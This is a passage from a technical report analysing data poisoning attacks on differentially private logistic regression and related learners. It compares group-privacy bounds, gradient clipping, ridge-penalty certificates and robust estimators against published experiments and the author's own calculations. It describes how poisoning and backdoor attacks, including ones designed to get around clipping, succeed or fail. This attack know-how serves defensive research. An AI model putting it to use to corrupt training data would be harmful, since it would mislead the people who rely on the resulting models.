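Ma and colleagues count the attack as successful against both objective and output perturbation because it pushed the average loss on the attacker's labels below log 2, the loss of a 50% prediction. But an average below log 2 does not mean that every private model misclassifies these patients. The victim model was also poor before the attack. Under the standard formula, output perturbation here adds noise with an average length of 12 to a coefficient vector that cannot be longer than about 3 (own calculation).

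A similar attack on private linear regression, with ε = 1 and a dataset of 1,598 wines, raised the predicted quality of a low-quality wine. The attack used at most 100 poisoned records, about 6% of the data.

Ma and colleagues fixed k at 100 on the synthetic data and raised ε from 0.1 to 0.5, and the attack cost fell towards the proved lower bound. For costs that cannot be negative, this bound was already close to zero at ε = 0.1, since e^(−10) is about 0.00005. The cost therefore fell because there was less noise to hinder the attacker, and the experiment does not test how quickly the theorem's protection weakens as ε grows (own observation).

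### Why the attacks fall short of the proved limit

Ma and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the gap between their attacks and the theorem. The theorem may be too pessimistic, since it uses only the learner's privacy property, or the attacks may be too weak.

The ridge penalty allows a test of the first explanation. With the same noise, k changed points can move the private fit by at most 2k/(nΛ), which is 0.2k here. Moving the coefficients by one unit changes the average loss on the evaluation set by at most 0.42. For large k, a limit on the length of the coefficient vector gives a tighter bound. The table compares these limits with group privacy for label aversion, starting from a clean loss of 0.60, the highest possible value (own calculation). It assumes noise with an average length of 40, which fits the reported cost of 2.12.

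| Points changed | Highest loss under group privacy | Highest loss given the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 13,000 | 2.6 |
| 317 | 35 trillion | 2.6 |

With all points changed, the attack reached 1.79. A stronger attack could reach at most 2.6, so nearly all of the gap comes from the theorem's bound being loose for this learner. The theorem is still correct, because it covers every learner with ε = 0.1, including those without a penalty, which may be far more fragile.

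At ten points the two limits are similar, and both are well above the loss of 0.60 that the attack reached. In a rough estimate of the best possible attack (own calculation), each changed point can push the coefficients towards the attacker's goal with a gradient of about 1.1. About 0.7 of this comes from the point's new position and 0.4 from removing the original point's gradient. The curvature of the objective in that direction is about 26, so ten points move the coefficients by about 0.4. The evaluation loss changes by about 0.15 per unit of movement, so ten points change it by about 0.06 in either direction.

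The losses under the best attacks should therefore differ by about 0.12, and the reported losses, 0.49 and 0.60, differ by 0.11. The same movement would lower the parameter-targeting cost from about 4.1 to 3.4, and the reported cost is 3.43. This estimate ignores some effects of the noise, but it suggests that the attacks with ten points were already close to the best possible. The second explanation therefore accounts for little of the gap.

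### Does the noise protect the model?

Output perturbation adds noise after training, so the noise cannot reduce the attacker's average influence on the coefficients (own deduction). The average private model moves exactly as far as the noiseless fit. The penalty and the cap on feature length together limit this movement.

DP-SGD also limits each point's gradient and adds noise, and experimenters can vary the two separately. Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) did so in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* because they had noticed that the gradients of poisoned points tend to be longer than those of clean points and to point in different directions. They did not calculate the privacy guarantee and looked only for settings that stopped attacks.

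Their first test used logistic regression to tell dresses from coats in Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, with 10,800 clean training images. The attacker added up to 40 poisoned images per 100 clean ones, so α was at most 29%. At that maximum, random label flips reduced the ordinary model's accuracy by 2.8%. Clipping gradients to length 4 limited the drop to 1.1%, but adding noise as well made the drop larger again. The noise multiplier never exceeded 0.1, whereas the DP-SGD certificates described earlier used 3. The test therefore shows that clipping helps without noise, but it didn't measure the effect of the larger amount of noise needed for privacy.

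Clipping failed against a stronger attack by Steinhardt and colleagues. The ordinary model lost 17.8% of its accuracy, and the model with gradients clipped to length 2 lost 21.7%. The 4,320 poisoned images were 3,970 copies of one coat image and 350 copies of two dress images. Clipping limits only the length of each gradient, so thousands of copies can still pull the model in the same direction. Hong and colleagues call such data unrealistic, and a defender who looked at the images would notice the copies.

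The second test targeted individual predictions. It used multiclass logistic regression on 10,000 shopping records from Purchase-100, divided into 100 classes. The attacker added poisoned records with correct labels while the defender was retraining an existing model. With a single poisoned record, the attack succeeded against 47% of the targets. Clipping to length 0.1 reduced this to 9%.

When the attacker could use several records, clipping alone no longer stopped the attack. It succeeded at least 95% of the time, although it needed an average of 5.4 records at the tightest clipping, compared with 1.1 at the loosest. Noise did help in this test, as a noise multiplier of 0.4 reduced the success rate to 7% and raised the average number of records needed to 27.5. But the model also lost about three quarters of its accuracy, so an attacker would have had little reason to target it. Goldblum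 and colleagues credit both clipping and noise for the study's results, an explanation that fits this second test better than the first.

### A private model that looked more vulnerable

Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, argue that differential privacy itself is not a defence. They tested logistic regression on a version of the synthetic data above with every point scaled to length 1, and on MNIST images of the handwritten digits 3 and 5. They attacked 100 test points one at a time, each time replacing five training points with mislabelled copies of the test point.

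They measured vulnerability as

(loss of the defended model after poisoning − loss of the ordinary model on clean data) / (loss of the ordinary model after poisoning − loss of the ordinary model on clean data)

where each loss is the loss on the target point. A perfect defence scores 0, and a model without any defence scores 1. The table gives the median over the 100 targets.

| Defence | Setting | Synthetic data | MNIST |
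|---|---|---|---|
| Objective perturbation | ε = 0.5 | 4.3 | 27.3 |
| Objective perturbation | ε = 1 | 2.0 | 16.5 |
| Objective perturbation | ε = 2 | 1.2 | 9.2 |
| Clipping without noise | Length 0.05 | – | 5.7 |
| Clipping without noise | Length 0.1 | – | 2.0 |
| Clipping without noise | Length 0.2 | – | 0.2 |
| Clipping without noise | Length 0.4 | – | 0.9 |

By this measure, objective perturbation was worse than no defence, and stronger privacy made it worse still. Clipping without noise did better, but even clipping to length 0.2 improved on the ordinary model for only 60% of the targets. Oprea and Jagielski conclude that the successes reported for DP-SGD probably come from clipping.

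However, their measure mixes two kinds of harm (own analysis). The numerator adds the harm that noise does to the model on clean data to the harm that poisoning then does to the noisy model. The first term can be large even if the attack has no effect. It is divided by the harm to the ordinary model, so it counts for more when that harm is small. MNIST has about 11,500 training images of these two digits, and replacing five of them does little to the ordinary model, which probably explains why the scores there are so high.

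So the scores do not show that poisoning moves a private model further than an ordinary one. Oprea and Jagielski say their results do not contradict those of Ma and colleagues, who compared private models with and without poisoning. The group privacy theorem also applies to that comparison.

Their measure is still the right one for choosing a model, because someone who receives a wrong prediction does not care whether noise or poison caused it. Noise and poison also tend to affect the same test points. For each test point, Oprea and Jagielski compared the damage from poisoning with the share of private models that classified the point correctly. The correlation was −0.96 on the synthetic data and −0.83 on MNIST. Either can probably cause errors easily on points near the boundary between the classes.

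### What clipping can prove on its own

For logistic regression, clipping provides a certificate even without noise (own deduction). Suppose every feature vector has length at most 1, and the learner clips each point's gradient to length C but leaves the ridge penalty unclipped. The clipped gradient of the logistic loss is the ordinary gradient of another convex loss, which grows more slowly for badly misclassified points. The stability argument for the ridge penalty therefore still works, except that each point now pulls with a gradient of at most C:

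‖θ_poisoned − θ_clean‖ ≤ 2αC/Λ

With Λ = 0.01, C = 0.2 and 1% poisoning, no score can move by more than 0.4, so poisoning cannot change a predicted label when the model's predicted probability is above 60% or below 40%. Without clipping, those thresholds are 88% and 12%.

With clipping at C = 0.2, the longest possible coefficient vector still has a length of about 5.3, because a dataset can produce a vector that long without any clean gradient exceeding 0.2. Scores can therefore stay large enough for the certificate to be useful. On such a dataset, some predictions remain certified with up to 13% poisoning, compared with 2.6% without clipping. Most real datasets contain points that the model gets badly wrong, and clipping reduces their influence too, so the gain will usually be smaller.

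This certificate applies to the exact minimum of the clipped objective. Oprea and Jagielski also used no noise in their clipping experiments, but they tested only one simple attack, so their results alone could not establish such a limit.

### Attacks designed for clipping

Jagielski and colleagues used poisoning to measure how private DP-SGD is, and showed that a failed attack can be misleading. Group privacy limits how reliably anyone can detect k poisoned points from the trained model, so reliable detection rules out small values of ε.

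A standard backdoor attack on Fashion-MNIST suggested only that ε was at least 0.11, even when the learner clipped gradients but added no noise. DP-SGD has no privacy guarantee without noise, so the low bound reflected the weakness of the attack.

Ordinary attacks depend on large gradients, which clipping reduces. Jagielski and colleagues therefore looked for the direction in which the clean data vary least. The model's coefficients also vary least in that direction from one training run to the next, so even a small shift is easy to detect. The attacker adds k copies of one point along that direction and gives them the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

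In several standard settings, this attack gave lower limits on ε that were about ten times as high as those from earlier methods and within a factor of about ten of the upper limits from theory. A better privacy analysis could therefore reduce ε in those settings by at most a factor of about ten, and the number of poisoned points that group privacy covers could grow by at most the same factor (own deduction). These results do not measure the harm to users, because an attack that is easy to detect in the coefficients may cause few wrong predictions.

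### Backdoors in private neural networks

Razmi, Lou and Xiong (2023), in *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?*, tested backdoor attacks on several private training methods. All their models were neural networks, so the results are only indirect evidence about logistic regression. The closest to logistic regression is their CIFAR-10 experiment, where they trained only the last layers of a network pretrained on other photos.

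The attacker put a small patch on images from one class and relabelled them as another. The strongest attack poisoned half of the class, or 5% of all CIFAR-10 training images (own conversion). Without a defence, the model then assigned the attacker's label to 98% of patched test images from that class. When the attacker poisoned only a tenth of the class, or 1% of all images, DP-SGD with ε = 1 stopped the attack almost completely.

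That is about 500 poisoned images, for which group privacy allows a factor of e^500 and so gives no guarantee. The DP-SGD certificates described earlier covered about 48 changes to the same dataset, in a different training setup. The experiment shows that a private learner can resist an attack with far more poisoned images than its proved guarantee covers, but Razmi and colleagues used standard patches that were not designed to get around clipping.

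In their experiments, more noise at a fixed clipping length also made the backdoor less successful, although it reduced accuracy. How well DP-SGD worked depended on the clipping length, learning rate and optimiser as well, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about it.

The best defence in Razmi and colleagues' tests was a version of PATE without noise. PATE trains models on separate parts of the data, 200 of them in this case, uses their votes to label a public dataset, and trains a final model on those labels. The private version adds noise to the votes. Razmi and colleagues left out the noise and discarded every image on which too few models agreed. For CIFAR-10, at least 180 of the 200 had to agree. This version has no privacy guarantee, and its protection comes from splitting the data and from the voting rule.

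Subtler attacks can be harder to stop. *Witches' Brew* (2020) describes poisoned images distributed much like clean ones, so filters can barely distinguish the two. On CIFAR-10, reducing the attack's success rate below 15% required so much gradient noise that the network lost more than 20% of its validation accuracy.

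## What the protection costs in accuracy

On a dataset of about 45,000 people's incomes, private logistic regression at ε = 0.1 raised the error rate from 15% to at least 22%. Even at that ε, group privacy covers only a few poisoned records. Much of the lost accuracy comes from the strong ridge penalty that the private methods need, not from the noise. Robust estimators can lose less accuracy on clean data, as long as the defender does not greatly overestimate the amount of poisoning.

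### How long the noise is

Output perturbation adds a random vector with an average length of 2p/(nΛε) to the coefficients. Poisoning k points can move the penalised fit by at most 2k/(nΛ), so the average noise length equals the maximum shift from p/ε poisoned points (own derivation). However, group privacy is informative only up to about 1/ε points, where the factor e^(kε) reaches 2.7. With p = 20 features and ε = 0.1, the noise is on average as large as the maximum shift from 200 poisoned points, but the guarantee is useful only against about ten.

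Most of this noise points in directions that hardly affect a given prediction. For an input of length 1, it changes the score by a standard deviation of

√(p + 1) · 2/(nΛε)

With 20 features, that is still 4.6 times the largest shift that 1/ε points could cause (own calculation).

At a fixed ε, more data shrinks the noise. With 20 features, Λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, its average length is 4 for 10,000 points and 0.04 for a million. But the factor stays below 2 only for up to six poisoned points, however large the dataset, so the protected share shrinks at the same rate as the noise. Keeping the factor at 2 for a fixed poisoned share α requires ε = log 2/(αn), which makes the average length 2pα/(Λ log 2) for any n. At 1% poisoning, that is 58 in this example, while the largest possible poisoning shift is 2. The ratio between the two is p/log 2 for any α and Λ. The noise in a single score then has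 a standard deviation of about 13, while no score can exceed 5.3, so the noise would flip the sign of even the most confident possible prediction about a third of the time (own calculation).

Choosing another Λ does not solve the problem, because a stronger penalty shrinks the coefficients along with the noise. Suppose the feature vectors have length 1 and are spread evenly over all directions in p = 20 dimensions, and the true scores are typically around 1. The penalised coefficient vector is then at most 1/(1 + 4pΛ) times as long as the true one. Even with unlimited data and the best Λ, the private model and the true model assign the same label to at most about 53% of inputs at 1% poisoning, 74% at 0.1% and 97% at 0.01% (own calculation).

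These figures concern one mechanism and one way of proving protection. Other private learners need less noise. *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) gives the best possible excess loss under (ε, δ)-differential privacy as of order √p/(nε) for convex losses with bounded gradients, and p/(n²ε²) for strongly convex ones. Substituting ε = log 2/(αn) turns these into

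√p · α/log 2 and p · α²/(log 2)²

Neither shrinks with more data, according to this report's own substitution. A better mechanism therefore reduces the accuracy lost for each extra feature, but protecting against a fixed share of poisoned data still loses a lot of accuracy because of group privacy. The ridge certificate uses a different proof that avoids the noise altogether.

### Output and objective perturbation compared

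Objective perturbation usually disturbs the coefficients less than output perturbation does. It adds a random linear term to the objective, which moves the solution by the size of that term divided by the curvature, and the training data increase the curvature. Output perturbation has to add enough noise for the worst dataset, where the penalty supplies all the curvature. With evenly spread feature vectors of length 1 in 20 dimensions and Λ = 0.001, the data can make the objective up to 13 times more curved than the penalty alone (own calculation).

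Chaudhuri and colleagues prove bounds on how much data is needed to get within g of the loss of a reference vector of length B. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the largest privacy term is pB²/(g^1.5 · ε) for output perturbation and, when p exceeds B, pB/(gε) for objective perturbation. With B = 5 and g = 0.01, the term for output perturbation is 50 times the term for objective perturbation (own calculation).

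Their experiments on the Adult dataset show how the penalty and the noise interact. The task was to use 105 features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and always answering "no" gives an error of about 25%. The first four columns below contain their settings and results at ε = 0.1. The last three are this report's calculations for the roughly 40,700 training records in each run.

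| Λ | Error without noise | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation | Average length of output noise | Longest possible coefficient vector | Largest poisoning shift at α = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 16.5% | 51.8% | 82.5% | 516 | 53 | 20 |
| 0.0003 | 16.9% | 49.3% | 26.9% | 163 | 30 | 6.3 |
| 0.001 | 17.6% | 43.1% | 23.7% | 52 | 17 | 2 |
| 0.003 | 19.0% | 31.6% | 21.6% | 16 | 9.4 | 0.63 |
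| 0.01 | 23.2% | 24.0% | 23.1% | 5.2 | 5.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.03 | 24.8% | 24.6% | 24.8% | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.06 |

Output perturbation had its lowest error at Λ = 0.01, where the noise vector is on average about as long as the longest possible coefficient vector. That error was 8.6 percentage points higher than the lowest error without noise, which was 15.3% at a much smaller Λ. The stronger penalty alone accounts for 7.9 of those points. For objective perturbation at its best Λ, the penalty accounts for 3.6 points of the increase and the noise for 2.7 (own calculation).

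The 82.5% error rate in the first row probably comes from a fault in the experiment (own observation). The error rates of a coefficient vector and its opposite add up to 100%, so symmetric noise alone would give an average error rate of 50%. At this Λ the algorithm also raises the penalty to about 0.00024, close to the setting in the next row, where the error rate is 26.9%.

Protection reduced accuracy much less on an easier task, which was to recognise denial-of-service attacks among 70,000 network connections from the KDDCup99 dataset. The lowest error rates were 0.16% without noise, 3.0% with output perturbation and 1.1% with objective perturbation.

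These results do not include the accuracy lost by choosing Λ privately. Chaudhuri and colleagues picked the value with the lowest measured error, a step the privacy guarantee does not cover. An attacker could therefore also influence the model through the choice of Λ (own observation). Their private alternative trains a model for each candidate Λ on a separate part of the data, then picks one at random, favouring models that make fewer mistakes on one further part. With five candidates, each model trains on a sixth of the data, so output perturbation needs noise six times as large (own calculation). They considered the Adult dataset too small for this method.

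### Stability at the price of bias

The penalty stabilizes the fit by pulling the coefficients towards zero. It shrinks them most in directions where the data vary little, which changes the direction of the coefficient vector and can therefore change the predicted labels. Shortening the vector without changing its direction would move the probabilities towards 50% but leave the labels the same. On Adult, the error without noise rises with Λ until the model does no better than predicting "no" for everyone.

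A moderate penalty can still be a better trade-off than noise. At Λ = 0.003, the penalty lowers accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and the ridge certificate guarantees that 41 poisoned records shift a prediction's log-odds by at most 0.63. Those records therefore cannot flip predictions with a probability above 65% or below 35%. Adding noise to the objective lowers accuracy by another 2.7 points, and group privacy keeps the probability of a bad outcome within a factor of 2 for only six poisoned records (own calculation). The ridge certificate covers more predictions when the model is more confident.

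*Optimal Debiased Inference on Privatized Data via Indirect Estimation and Parametric Bootstrap* (2025) notes that the penalty in objective perturbation biases the private coefficients towards zero, and corrects for this when constructing confidence intervals. Such a correction also makes the coefficients less stable. For example, a correction that doubles every coefficient also doubles the shift an attacker can cause (own deduction).

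### When there are many features

When p is not much smaller than n, the usual error bounds are too loose to show whether a private learner is better than returning all zeros. Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2025), in *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*, derive exact limits for the case where p and n grow in proportion. In their setting, the feature vectors have length around 1, and κ² is the squared length of the true coefficient vector divided by p. For output perturbation with Gaussian noise, the squared error divided by p approaches

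(1 − s)²κ² + τ² + ν²

Here s is the fraction of the true vector that the penalised fit retains, τ² is the error from limited data, and ν² is the variance of the noise added to each coefficient. The penalty affects the first two terms, and privacy adds the third. A model with all coefficients set to zero has an error of κ², so if ν exceeds κ, the private model is worse than the all-zero model by this measure, however good the fit was before the noise was added.

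For objective perturbation, the noise enters the equations that determine the other terms, so the error it adds is harder to isolate. Dwork and colleagues solved the equations numerically and found that, at many privacy levels, which method has the lower error depends on the ratio p/n. The comparison also depends on which privacy bounds they use. In the Adult experiments, p/n was only 0.3%, so the advantage of objective perturbation there may not hold for data with many more features.

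Dwork and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the ordinary logistic regression fit can be biased with five or ten training points per feature, and that it usually does not exist beyond a certain ratio of features to points. Part of a private model's error on such data would therefore remain even without the privacy protection.

### Recent measurements

Newer experiments confirm that good accuracy is easiest to get at values of ε that offer little protection against poisoning.

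*Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) proposes a different noise distribution for objective perturbation. On the Real-sim dataset at ε = 10, the private model reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 93.5% without privacy. At ε = 0.1, a variant that tolerates approximate solutions reached about 87% on two other datasets, more than the same method with Gaussian noise did at ε = 1.

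Another mechanism adds noise to the records before training. In *Differential Privacy for Secure Machine Learning in Healthcare IoT-Cloud Systems* (2025), logistic regression on healthcare data with Laplace noise was 63.2% accurate at ε = 0.5 and 83.6% accurate at ε = 10. Its accuracy exceeded 80% only at ε = 5 and above.

To compare these settings, suppose training on clean data produces an unacceptable model 5% of the time. The last column shows how many records an attacker can change while this probability is still guaranteed to be at most 50% (own calculation, ignoring δ).

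| Method and data | Privacy | Result | Changed records covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective perturbation, Adult | ε = 0.1 | 78.4% accuracy (84.7% without privacy) | 23 |
| Objective perturbation with new noise, RCV1 | ε = 0.1 | 87.3% accuracy | 23 |
| Objective perturbation with new noise, Real-sim | ε = 10 | 94.5% accuracy (93.5% without privacy) | 0 |
| Noise added to healthcare records | ε = 0.5 | 63.2% accuracy | 4 |
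| Noise added to healthcare records | ε = 10 | 83.6% accuracy | 0 |

Private logistic regression loses some of its accuracy because of the learning method, not because of privacy itself. Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues compared it with PrivTab on 33 datasets in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026). PrivTab is a neural network that they had trained beforehand on simulated tables, and it turns a sensitive dataset into a private summary. It predicted better under strong and moderate privacy, and its advantage generally grew with the size of the dataset. It also took about 10 milliseconds to fit a dataset, while private logistic regression took minutes.

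Their main benchmark doesn't account for the part of the privacy budget needed to scale the features privately. All methods received features that had been shifted and scaled with exact statistics from the data, a step the privacy guarantee doesn't cover. An attacker could poison those statistics too (own observation).

### What robust estimators lose on clean data

On clean data, RoLR has a larger error than the ordinary fit (0.13 against 0.06). Feng and colleagues attribute this to RoLR maximising correlation instead of likelihood, and present the lost accuracy as a tradeoff for robustness. Both errors are lower than theory predicts, which casts doubt on them and on their ratio.

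In theory, with standard normal features and a true coefficient vector of length 1, correlation needs about 1.2 times as much data as the ordinary fit to estimate the direction equally well. At length 5, it needs 3.3 times as much (own calculations). The ratio grows because a longer vector makes the labels follow the features more closely, which improves the ordinary fit faster than it improves correlation.

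Feng and colleagues told reviewers that setting the number of points to ignore too high discards useful points and gradually increases the error. On clean data with unit variance and a true vector of length 1, the loss of accuracy is less gradual (own calculation). Ignoring 10% or 20% of the points hardly changes the error in direction, but the average contribution to the total at β* falls from 0.41 with no points ignored to 0.21 at 10% and 0.08 at 20%, before the collapse at about 27%.

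Excessive trimming makes RoLR easier to attack long before that point. If RoLR ignores 20% of the points and there are 20 features, the attack from the earlier counterexample can produce the zero vector by poisoning less than 2% of the data, instead of 7.8%. Ignoring too few points is also dangerous, because RoLR then has to count some of the poisoned points that agree most with a wrong direction, and only the length filter limits how much they add (own deduction).

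Trimmed likelihood has the opposite problem on clean data, as it makes the model overconfident (own example). In the first one-feature example, 90 of the 100 clean points have the label that matches their sign, and the ordinary fit gives the matching label a probability of 90%. The five points with the largest losses all have the rarer label, and dropping them raises the probability to 94.7%. The version by Awasthi and colleagues drops twice the assumed number of poisoned points, so a defender who assumes 5% poisoning drops all ten contradictory points. Only the cap on its size then limits the slope, and the predicted probabilities approach 100% if the cap is loose. The predicted labels stay correct, but a lender or doctor who relies on the probabilities would be misled.
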